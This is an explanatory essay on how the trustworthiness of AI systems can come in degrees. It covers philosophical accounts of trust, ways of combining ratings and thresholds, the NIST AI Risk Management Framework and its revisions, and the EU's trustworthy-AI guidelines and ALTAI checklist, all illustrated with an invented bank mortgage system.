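# Trustworthy AI as a matter of degree: technical, organisational and societal dimensions

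## What trustworthiness is and how it can come in degrees

"Trustworthy AI" is a common name for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. The phrase appears in laws, technical standards and company policies, usually with a list of qualities such as accuracy, security, fairness and transparency. An expert group advising the European Commission, for example, chose seven requirements. Such a list leaves open how much of each quality a system needs, and whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum", which means a system can have more or less of it. But people still have to make yes-or-no decisions about using a system, as when a bank decides whether to use software that helps it assess mortgage applications.

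### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of the trusting party. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system, together with the people and institutions behind it, deserves to be relied on for a given use.

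Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Con artists win trust they don't deserve. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe the reverse: a joker plants false evidence that an impeccably trustworthy person is dishonest. Nobody who sees that evidence should trust the person, but the person is as trustworthy as before. So if the bank surveys its customers and 80% say they are comfortable with the mortgage software, it has measured trust, but not whether the software rejects people who would have repaid their loans.

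Reliance is less demanding than trust. People rely on something, such as a seat belt or central heating, when they act on the assumption that it will do its job. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra, but disagree about what that is. One popular way to identify it is to look at what people feel when things go wrong. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch. People can fairly feel disappointed by these, but not betrayed. Ryan also borrows the case of an employer with sexist views who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to treat them well, but they don't trust him if they know his reasons.

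Kelp and Simion prefer an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. Coworkers can predict from experience that there will be sandwiches tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to them. On this reading, trust involves an expectation about what someone ought to do as well as a prediction of what they will do.

In management research, Mayer and colleagues gave a more practical breakdown, tracing trust to three perceived qualities of the trusted party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm might trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.

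Mayer and colleagues give the example of a potential mentor. A mentor with ability and integrity but no attachment to the employee might learn of the employee's mistake and use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor with no ability could seriously damage the employee's career. A perceived lack of any one of the three qualities can therefore undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues argued that trustworthiness is a continuum, and that meaningful trust can develop even when someone does not fully have all three. They left how low any one quality can fall before trust collapses as a question for research.

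### Why some philosophers say nobody can trust software

Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence and integrity don't, since a mortgage model has neither goodwill nor ill will towards applicants. Ryan uses this to argue against the idea of trustworthy AI. AI can inspire confidence and be competent, and people can be vulnerable to what it does. But it has no feelings that someone's trust could move, and nobody can hold it morally responsible, so it fails both the accounts that base trust on goodwill and those that base it on obligation. That leaves only the "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, and Ryan thinks this is just reliance. Zanotti and colleagues quote Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, calling the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

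Some writers define trust in AI without reference to motives. On one account that Zanotti and colleagues discuss, a physician trusts a diagnostic system once she relies on it and stops monitoring it. (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists as an open question whether close monitoring rules out trust even between people.) Zanotti and colleagues find the account too thin because it ignores the ethical choices that go into designing and using a system. They prefer to treat trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a shared core.

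Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that the technology has to be reliable, while the people and institutions around it have to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion defend the ordinary practice of talking about trust in technology itself. People say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's run-down one that hasn't passed a safety test in years, and anyone who holds that they are all mistaken needs to explain why.

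This dispute matters less to someone assessing an actual system than its language suggests. Ryan accepts that we can trust the organisations that build and use AI, and Song wants both the technology and the people to be up to standard. Both would want to know whether the bank's software works and whether the bank acts properly. The objection does matter for questions of blame, because Ryan reasonably worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. If the software wrongly refuses a family a mortgage, saying "the AI broke our trust" doesn't establish who should put it right.

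### Three dimensions of one mortgage system

In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer apply the ability, benevolence and integrity model to AI by judging the software together with the organisation that runs it. Their running example is also a bank that uses AI to help decide mortgage loans, and it separates three dimensions fairly cleanly.

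The technical dimension covers the software itself, including how well it predicts which borrowers will repay, whether a trivial change to an application changes its answer, and how hard it is for an intruder to tamper with it. The organisational dimension covers the people, procedures, incentives and oversight around the software, such as whether a loan officer can overrule it, whether anyone tests it again after interest rates move, and whether the bank pays its staff by the number of loans they approve. The societal dimension concerns the people affected, including whether some groups lose out, whether applicants accept this use of software at all, and whether someone the bank has refused can contest the decision. The EU's expert group drew a similar division, which Ryan summarises as the technology, the designers and organisations behind it, and the socio-technical systems around it.

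A good result on one dimension doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Singh and Mayer imagine that the software favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who object to such discrimination might see the system as high in benevolence but low in integrity. It might also predict repayments very well. In their reply to Song, Kelp and Simion make the stronger claim that a network can inflict systemic injustice, such as racism, even if every part of it works reliably and with perfect goodwill. If they are right, the bank could check its software and staff thoroughly and still learn little about the societal dimension.

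In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined which of these dimensions researchers study. They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two major AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). The search term "trustworthiness" returned 241 papers, 83 from AIES and 158 from FAccT. They dropped six extended abstracts, screened the other 235 papers, and kept 43 that contributed something to understanding trustworthiness, excluding literature reviews and papers that only called for more of it. Three of the researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.62 to 0.91 after rounds of discussion and recoding.

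Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that the field leans towards technical attributes and neglects the social and institutional side. That conclusion depends partly on their classing transparency and fairness as technical. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each, while robustness and security came up in only 4 each, and reliability and safety in 3 each. The classification is defensible, since anyone can compute the gap in approval rates between two groups from the software's outputs. But whether the gap is acceptable is a societal question, and whether a bank explains its refusals is largely an organisational one. Sorting the papers that way would show a weaker lean.

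The finding about checking is more solid. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 34 of the 43 papers (79%) gave no explicit method for verifying or validating trustworthiness, though their discussion puts the share at "nearly half". They also found researchers confusing trust with trustworthiness, by using questionnaires and people's readiness to follow an AI's advice to measure how much trust the system deserves. The sample leaves out the 2025 AIES papers, which were published too late, and a search for one word would miss a study of unfair lending that never uses it.

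### What "a matter of degree" can mean

Someone who calls the mortgage software "fairly trustworthy" could mean at least three things. They could mean that it has a fair amount of one property, such as 92% accuracy when the best rival reaches 96%. They could be summarising separate ratings, such as strong on accuracy, middling on security and poor on complaints, without combining them into a single score. Or they could be describing the evidence, meaning that the software seems good but nobody has checked it thoroughly.

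A product's measured quality is separate from how confident a buyer can be in that measurement. As an invented example, suppose two products each get 92% of their test loans right, but one vendor tested on 200 past loans and the other on 20,000. The margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / n), where n is the number of loans, which gives about 3.8 percentage points for the small test and 0.4 for the large one. A bank should therefore be much more confident in the product tested on 20,000 loans, even though the measured quality is the same. The margin accounts only for chance in which loans were drawn, and not for a vendor choosing loans that make the product look good.

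A year before their reply to critics, Simion and Kelp (2023) published *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which allows for degrees of trustworthiness while still letting us call something simply trustworthy or not. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they derive software's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from what the designers intended. Others come from a history of success, as when hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is partly why hearts still exist. When the two conflict, the function that comes from history takes priority. Their example is a cancer-detection AI that does everything its designers planned but, because of its design, can't recognise the simplest tumours. They count it as less trustworthy than an ordinary detector because such tools exist to find tumours.

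A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations there, and the closer it gets to that, the more trustworthy it is. The unqualified statement "this system is trustworthy" is true when the system comes close enough for the context of the conversation. That context determines which tasks are relevant, which Simion and Kelp call breadth, and how strong the disposition has to be for each, which they call depth. A doctor's patients and a hospital's stakeholders have different tasks in mind, so "Ann is a trustworthy physician" could be true in one conversation and false in the other.

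The same is true of mortgage software. Shareholders mostly care about defaults, while applicants care about getting a reason for a refusal. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring AI plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, since people need to know why they were refused in order to improve their chances. They see less need for explanation in complicated medical diagnosis because they think patients would understand little of it, though plenty of patients might disagree. Their definition also requires a system to be good enough at *every* task in the relevant set, though they allow more than one set to qualify. If the set includes giving reasons, a superb record on defaults would not make up for failing to give them. The account describes what the threshold depends on but doesn't give regulators a number for it.

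The main problem for Kelp and Simion's account is systems that do a dubious job well. Critics pointed to YouTube's recommender, which could meet all its obligations by keeping people watching, even while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as a criminal who carries out a hit promptly is a trustworthy gang member. They say moral norms govern whether and how people should use such a system, not how trustworthy it is. This is consistent, but it excludes much of the societal dimension from trustworthiness. A bank's lending software could count as trustworthy even if it shut a whole neighbourhood out of home ownership, provided its only function was to pick profitable loans. The EU's expert group uses the word more broadly, since it counts societal well-being among its requirements.

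In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) follows Jacovi and colleagues in treating trustworthiness more concretely, as the ability to keep a set of predefined commitments, or "contracts", typically one for each capability. A contract might be to keep accuracy above 90%, to hold the false positive rate across demographic groups to at most 7.5%, or to stay online 99.9% of the time over any 30 days. Together, the contracts make up the system's trustworthiness profile. The bank could add a contract of its own, such as a deadline for answering appeals.

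Ferrario also defines a function that merges the levels of the separate capabilities into one trustworthiness level at a given time. In a toy case where accuracy is the only contract, the level is 1 for accuracy of 0.9 or more, 0.5 for accuracy from 0.7 up to 0.9, and 0 below that. Accuracy of 0.90 and 0.99 therefore give the same level, as do 0.70 and 0.89, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 halves it. Merging several contracts hides more differences. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting robots that may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety but count as identical because their overall levels are the same. The warehouse's managers, who know how much the machines differ in design and upkeep, reasonably find this hard to accept.

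### Two systems and three verdicts

An aggregation rule combines several ratings into one, and the choice of rule can determine which system ranks highest. Suppose the bank is choosing between two mortgage systems, with invented scores from 0 to 1 on each dimension.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Organisational | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Societal | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Average of the three | 0.77 | 0.75 |
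| Lowest of the three (weakest-link rule) | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Technical test with its line at 0.90 | pass | fail |

A scores slightly higher than B on the average, but B scores much higher under the weakest-link rule, which sets the overall rating equal to the lowest single rating. The technical test passes A and fails B without taking the 0.40 into account.

The ranking by average is sensitive to the weights. The societal score has a weight of one third, and if the bank raises that above roughly 36% and splits the rest equally, B ranks ahead of A. The weakest-link rule is crude, because A's rating would stay the same if its technical score rose from 0.95 to 0.99 or fell to 0.50.

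The literature doesn't settle which rule to use for combining the components of trustworthiness. Singh and Mayer build a grid of questions, with ability, benevolence and integrity as rows and fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency as columns, and suggest summing across rows or columns. Summing, like averaging, lets a strength offset a weakness. Simion and Kelp's "every task" condition is closer to a weakest-link rule, in which the lowest score determines the overall level. Mayer and colleagues fall between the two, since they hold that a shortfall in any one component can undermine trust but doesn't always do so.

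All of this also assumes that 0.40 for societal effects and 0.95 for technical quality belong on the same scale, which is disputed. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to make such characteristics comparable, and no ground truth about how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents. An average makes sense only if a tenth of a point is worth the same on every dimension. The weakest-link rule requires only that the bank can say which score is worse. Separate pass/fail lines for each dimension need no common scale at all, which is a real advantage. With a line at 0.70 on each, B passes and A fails, and nobody has to weigh accuracy against a fair hearing.

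### What a pass/fail test throws away

A single pass/fail test measures one property of a system, at one time and in one setting, against one threshold. It leaves out the system's other properties, its behaviour at other times and in other settings, and how far the result was from the threshold.

System A passes with its 0.40 because the assessment is limited to one property. Ferrario notes that a system's capabilities can also degrade over time as conditions change after deployment, until its designers retrain it. A mortgage model that passed when interest rates were 2% may be unreliable when they reach 6%, but its certificate will be unchanged.

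The setting matters because organisations maintain the same product differently. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy identical copies of a tool that spots small fractures in X-rays. One retrains its copy often, on carefully chosen data, and evaluates it rigorously. The other retrains less often, on poorer data, without proper validation. Over time the copies come to differ in accuracy, reliability and robustness, although they would have performed identically in a test on delivery day.

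A cut-off also discards information. If it is set at 0.90, a product at 0.89 fails and one at 0.90 passes, while products at 0.90 and 0.99 get the same verdict. The difference between a narrow fail and a narrow pass can easily be smaller than the measurement error. In the test on 200 loans, a product that measured 92% could really be at 89%, so its pass might be luck. The bank can recover much of the information a verdict loses by testing more properties, more often and in more places. It still needs a cut-off to decide whether to use the software, but it can record the score and its margin of error alongside the verdict.

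## The NIST risk framework: trustworthiness as a spectrum

The idea that trustworthiness "ranges across a spectrum" comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. NIST is the US federal agency for measurement and standards. In a 2020 law, Congress directed it to produce the guide, and version 1.0 came out in January 2023. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the guide is voluntary and meant for organisations of every size and sector.

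In the NIST framework, risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. The framework covers trustworthiness because NIST thinks making a system more trustworthy can reduce the harm it does.

### How three classes became one list

NIST developed the framework in public over about eighteen months, starting with a request for information in July 2021. That October, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) built on the responses and sorted the sources of risk largely by how they could be measured. It classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and security as technical attributes. Developers control these directly, and NIST thought a mostly automated process could measure them against thresholds in a system's requirements. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias were socio-technical attributes, which need human judgement. Fairness, accountability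 and transparency were guiding principles, which NIST thought depended too much on context to measure consistently.

The classes were inconsistent from the start. The paper introduces privacy as a guiding principle but lists it under socio-technical attributes a few pages later, and it introduces transparency as a socio-technical attribute but later lists it as a guiding principle.

In the same paper, NIST noted that experts make a yes-or-no judgement about whether a drug or medical device is safe and effective. They judge this relative to the state of the art and to what society expects, and regulators revise their standards over time. So although the measurements behind a drug approval can come in degrees, somebody still has to decide how much safety is enough.

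Two months later, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) set out most of the framework's final structure. It also proposed "implementation tiers", which would have helped organisations judge and communicate whether they had adequate processes, tools and expert staff for the risks they faced. The tiers were the closest NIST came to grading the organisational dimension. The next two drafts omitted them, though in the first of these NIST offered to restore them if people found them helpful.

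That next draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), appeared in March and kept the three classes. It also said that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected to this in comments on the draft. McClean wrote that a company can gain trust just by communicating better, and that riskier systems, such as driverless vehicles, should need higher levels of trustworthiness. The first point is about trust, which a company can gain without deserving it. The second is a good one, because it separates how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it needs to be. In version 1.0, NIST makes only the weaker claim that improving trustworthiness can reduce risk.

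The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), came out in August and replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes this as one of the draft's most significant changes. Version 1.0 keeps the seven, with slightly different wording. Its chapter on them, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), describes every one as socio-technical, so in effect the socio-technical class absorbed the other two.

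| Class in March 2022 | Contents | Place in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Valid and reliable |
| Technical characteristics | Resilience or security | Secure and resilient |
| Socio-technical characteristics | Explainability, interpretability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Socio-technical characteristics | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
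| Socio-technical characteristics | Safety | Safe |
| Socio-technical characteristics | Managing bias | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Guiding principles | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Guiding principles | Accountability, transparency | Accountable and transparent |

NIST was probably right to drop the classes. Even accuracy, which looks like the most technical quality, is measured by a figure that depends on what people chose to test. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid their mortgages, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If it tests its software only on past loans, it can get an excellent score that doesn't hold for all applicants. Deciding what to do about that takes human judgement.

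But removing the classes also removed a useful attempt to show readers which qualities a computer could score and which ones people would have to debate.

### The seven characteristics

In NIST's diagram of the characteristics, "valid and reliable" forms the base. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST puts accuracy and robustness under the same heading and warns that they can be in tension.

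NIST calls this characteristic a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the bank's mortgage software predicts repayment no better than a coin toss, protecting applicants' data and explaining every decision won't make it trustworthy.

Under the definition NIST uses, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A resilient system can return to normal after something unexpected goes wrong. Security includes resilience and also protection against attacks, such as tampering with the training data or stealing the model. Privacy covers freedom from intrusion and people's control over information about themselves.

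NIST distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability, two terms that sound like synonyms. Transparency is about what happened, explainability is about how the system reached its decision, and interpretability is about why it did so and what that means for the user. If a bank refuses a loan applicant, transparency could mean disclosing that software scored the application, and explainability could mean describing how the software combines income, debts and payment history. Interpretability could mean telling the applicant that her debts are too high for a loan of this size, which is the only one of the three facts she can do something about.

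NIST distinguishes systemic bias in organisations and society, statistical bias from sources such as unrepresentative samples, and cognitive bias in how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Dealing with harmful bias doesn't guarantee fairness. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities can't access.

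"Accountable and transparent" appears in the diagram as a vertical box because it relates to all the other characteristics. NIST points out that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. Transparency is therefore both a quality in its own right and a source of evidence about the others, which makes it awkward to score. If a bank disclosed nothing but had excellent software, its low transparency score would reflect other people's doubts more than any fault in the predictions.

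Accountability depends on transparency, since an applicant can hardly contest a decision if she doesn't know how the bank made it. In comments to NIST on the August draft, McClean argued that "accountable" doesn't describe an AI system, because only people and organisations can be accountable. That seems correct. NIST kept the word in version 1.0, but noted that accountability and transparency also relate to processes inside the system and to its external setting. This adds the organisational dimension to what otherwise looks like a list of product features.

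### Four functions applied to one bank

NIST sets out four functions for putting these qualities into practice: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into categories and subcategories, most of them short statements of something an organisation should have done. Govern applies throughout, while most organisations would start by mapping the context, then measure the risks and manage them. One subcategory from each function, applied to the mortgage software with invented figures, shows how this could work.

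Under Govern 3.2, the bank defines who does what when people and AI work together, including who oversees the system. It might let loan officers overrule the software if they write down why, and it might have a named manager review those decisions every month.

Under Map 1.5, the bank decides and records its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Suppose it decides that approval rates for men and women with similar finances should differ by no more than 5 percentage points. NIST doesn't set a figure, so the bank could also have chosen 2 or 10.

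Under Measure 2.11, organisations evaluate fairness and bias. The bank runs the software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar finances, and it approves 62% of the men and 55% of the women. The 7-point gap is above the bank's tolerance. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or 4.3 points, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 11.3 points. NIST wants organisations to report uncertainty along with their results, and here the uncertainty means that the bank has probably missed its target but can't be sure.

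In NIST's framework, graded measurements inform yes-or-no decisions but don't replace them. Under Manage 1.1, the bank determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it. It could abandon the software, retrain it and test it on more people, or let it approve loans while sending every refusal to a loan officer. NIST also expects an initial "go/no-go" decision right after mapping, before the bank has measured anything.

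The measure function's wording also varies between characteristics. Under Measure 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable. Under Measure 2.6, it demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk doesn't exceed its tolerance. For security, privacy and fairness, it only has to evaluate or examine the characteristic and record the results. A bank that found a 30-point gap between men and women and recorded it would have met Measure 2.11. It would have to deal with the gap under the manage function, according to a tolerance it had set itself.

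### A spectrum with a weakest link

NIST's key sentence describes trustworthiness as "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". In the preceding sentence, NIST notes that trade-offs are usually involved, that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and that some matter more than others in a given situation. The passage gives no worked example and cites no study, so it is a principle and not a finding, but it is still fair to ask whether its parts are consistent.

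Trustworthiness can lie on a spectrum and still be limited by its weakest link. Even under a strict weakest-link rule, the overall rating is the lowest of several graded ratings, so it is also graded. If a system's lowest rating rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the system moves up the spectrum.

The rule also allows an organisation to leave out characteristics that don't apply, and the result is then the lowest remaining rating. But leaving one out can never lower the result, and often raises it. If the mortgage software gets 0.40 for fairness and its next-lowest rating is 0.75, the bank can raise the result from 0.40 to 0.75 by deciding that fairness doesn't apply. Whoever chooses the characteristics can therefore greatly affect the result, and should choose them before seeing the ratings. NIST's functions offer some protection, since mapping usually comes before measuring. Under Measure 1.1, organisations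 also document any characteristics that they won't or can't measure.

This may explain why "valid and reliable" has a special place in the diagram. Under a strict weakest-link rule, every characteristic would be necessary, so there would be no reason to single one out. The diagram makes more sense if validity is the only characteristic that applies in every setting.

The strict weakest-link rule handles trade-offs poorly. Suppose a system is rated 0.60 for interpretability and 0.90 for accuracy. Under the rule, a change that raised interpretability to 0.61 would be an improvement even if accuracy fell to 0.70, however important accuracy was. NIST says that analysis can reveal that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that what to do about it depends on the values at stake. NIST therefore can't mean the rule literally, because the rule would settle such trade-offs automatically.

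A looser reading, which builds on McClean's point about driverless vehicles, works better. The "weakest" characteristic could be the one that falls furthest short of what the situation requires. For example, a hospital's X-ray tool and a bank's mortgage software could have identical ratings even though the two organisations have different needs.

| | Rating of both systems | Level the hospital needs | Level the bank needs |
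|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Explainable and interpretable | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Privacy-enhanced | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The strict rule gives both systems 0.60, which implies that both organisations should improve their explanations. Measured against need, the hospital should improve accuracy, where its system is 0.10 short, and the bank should improve explanation, where its system is 0.15 short. On this reading, the claims fit together. The ratings form a spectrum, the worst shortfall limits overall trustworthiness, and characteristics that don't matter in a given setting need no minimum level. This reading also resembles Simion and Kelp's account, in which context determines which tasks count and how well a system has to do them.

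NIST supplies neither the scale nor the required levels, so nobody could calculate a score from its advice to look for the worst shortfall. The advice is still sensible, and it improves on the August draft, where NIST wrote that "trustworthiness is greater than the sum of its parts". NIST warns against adding up separate scores in both versions, but the later one gives an assessor a better idea of where to look.

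### Trade-offs and who sets the numbers

NIST names several conflicts between the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Making a system easier to interpret can weaken privacy, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which affects decisions about fairness.

The conflict over sparse data is the least obvious. One common way to protect privacy is to add random noise to counts before sharing them. Suppose the noise changes the number of approved applicants by 3. In a group of 2,000 people, this moves the approval rate by 0.15 percentage points. In a group of 20, it moves the rate by 15 points, and an auditor working from the noisy figures can no longer tell whether the bank treats that group fairly. Fair treatment is therefore hardest to check for small groups, whose members are also most at risk of being identified in the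 data.

In the 2021 taxonomy paper, NIST had described a more direct clash, in which checking for fairness often requires data that some people consider private. The bank can't compare approval rates for two ethnic groups unless it knows, or guesses, which applicants belong to which.

NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts in a transparent and justifiable way, and doesn't rank the characteristics for them. It also leaves organisations to choose the metrics and thresholds. In the March 2022 draft, NIST applied this principle to the socio-technical class, although the same draft described the right threshold for accuracy as highly dependent on context. After dropping the classes, NIST applied the principle to every characteristic. It also softened the wording, from saying in the August draft that organisations "must" use human judgement to saying in version 1.0 that they "should".

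### Whether anyone can fail

One objection to the framework is that an organisation cannot fail it. The organisation decides whether to use it and which subcategories to adopt. It also chooses its own metrics, sets its own risk tolerance and, in many cases, runs its own tests. NIST encourages independent review but doesn't require it. In the March draft, NIST ruled out using the framework to certify an AI system, and in August it added that the framework is not a compliance mechanism. So when a software vendor advertises that it follows the framework, a buyer learns very little about the software.

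NIST chose this design partly because it wanted one guide for every sector and use, and no single error rate suits both a film recommender and a tool that reads X-rays. It considers acceptable risk specific to the context and likely to change with policies and norms. It thinks system owners, industries, communities and regulators should be among those who set thresholds. It also wanted the guide to work under any legal regime, at a time when AI policy was unsettled. Finally, it thought that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire by creating unrealistic expectations and diverting resources from the risks that matter most.

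NIST allows for thresholds but leaves it to others to set exactly where they fall. In the March draft, NIST defined thresholds as values that trigger a response, and accepted that some risks are bad enough to raise the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. In the August draft, NIST wrote that when severe harms are actually occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can reduce the risks sufficiently.

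McClean's comments on the March draft give an example of a modest but useful threshold. A company worried about its customer service chatbot could count the customers who give up on it each day and ask for a human. If the number reaches 20, a manager might launch a review. The company has then committed to acting at a definite point without having to grade the chatbot as a pass or fail.

NIST's reasons for not setting one universal numerical risk tolerance are convincing, but they are less convincing as grounds for letting organisations keep their own tolerances private. Under Govern 4.2, teams document the risks of their technology and communicate about its impacts "more broadly", with no mention of telling outsiders what tolerance they set or whether they met it. NIST also conceded in the March draft that, where people can't agree on thresholds, a risk management framework may not yet be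 readily applicable. This exception is large because the hard cases are often those where people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The objection goes too far if it means that the framework has no force. The bank in the example wrote down a tolerance of 5 points and then measured a gap of 7. If it goes ahead anyway, it leaves a record that it exceeded its own limit, which an auditor, a journalist or a court might read. The framework has this force only if an organisation sets itself a standard and somebody checks whether it met that standard.

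### Revisions since 2023

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a policy document rather than an executive order. NIST explains in a notice above the text of version 1.0 that the plan tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The chapter on the seven characteristics mentions neither misinformation nor climate change, so deleting those references would not change it. The instruction on diversity would affect more of the framework, because the heading of Govern 3 is about prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2 includes teams that reflect demographic diversity. NIST could rewrite both and still keep fairness as a characteristic, along with Govern 3's entry on human oversight. But the episode shows that trustworthiness is a "social concept" in a literal sense,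 because a government can change which considerations count. Under a weakest-link reading, removing a consideration never makes a system look worse.

In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a NIST concept note dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a "profile" for critical infrastructure, which means a version of the guidance for one kind of use. It will use the same trustworthiness characteristics. Operators would work out what they require of an AI system and tell developers and suppliers. Sheh and Stanley expect those requirements to be strict, and they list predictable behaviour, explainability, failing safely, and "graceful degradation", which means losing performance gradually instead of collapsing. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that checks for conditions outside the range in which it has been verified.

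The note contains no numerical thresholds, but it does indicate where they could come from. The people who run a power plant can state how reliable the plant's software has to be much better than anyone writing a general guide can. If they did, a supplier could fall short of a stated requirement, which is hard to do under the general framework.

The framework's name is also changing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and "AI" with "SI". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies were still using the old term. On 9 December NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management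 Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, and asked for public comment.

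## The European Union: seven requirements and a legal line

The European Union also began with voluntary guidance on trustworthy AI, which an expert group published in 2019. It then passed a law, the AI Act, that determines whether a company may put a given system on the market. Most of the qualities in the guidance come in degrees, so lawmakers had to decide where to draw the legal line and who should draw it.

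### Three components and seven requirements

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Under the Guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is social as well as technical, because a system can do harm even if everyone behind it means well. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, each component is necessary but not sufficient. For example, mortgage software that breaks discrimination law isn't trustworthy, even if it predicts repayment well.

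The group left the lawful component to existing law and turned the other two into seven requirements. The bank's mortgage software raises questions under each.

| Requirement | A question about the mortgage software |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can a loan officer overrule it? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Does it still work when interest rates change? |
| Privacy and data governance | Are the data accurate, and does the bank protect them? |
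| Transparency | Do applicants know that software scored them? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does it refuse some groups more often without good reason? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does it shut a neighbourhood out of home ownership? |
| Accountability | Can an outsider audit it? |

The group considered the seven requirements equally important and gave them no weights or scores. It expected them to conflict and asked organisations to document how they resolved each conflict. But it called some rights, such as human dignity, absolute, so that nobody may balance them against other goods, in passages quoted in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023). Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the group said that development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

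### A self-assessment list with no pass mark

The Guidelines ended with a draft checklist, which the Commission piloted in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020.

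Some of its questions need an answer in degrees. One is "How exposed is the AI system to cyber-attacks?" Another is whether a low level of accuracy could have critical or damaging consequences, and the bank must decide what counts as low to answer it. A third is whether the organisation has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use of the system.

Most of the other questions look like they need only a yes or no, such as whether the system has a stop button or whether the organisation "red-teamed" it by having people deliberately attack it. But a yes to the red-teaming question could mean an afternoon's work or six months'. A conscientious team would record how much it did, though a team could also tick the box without giving that detail.

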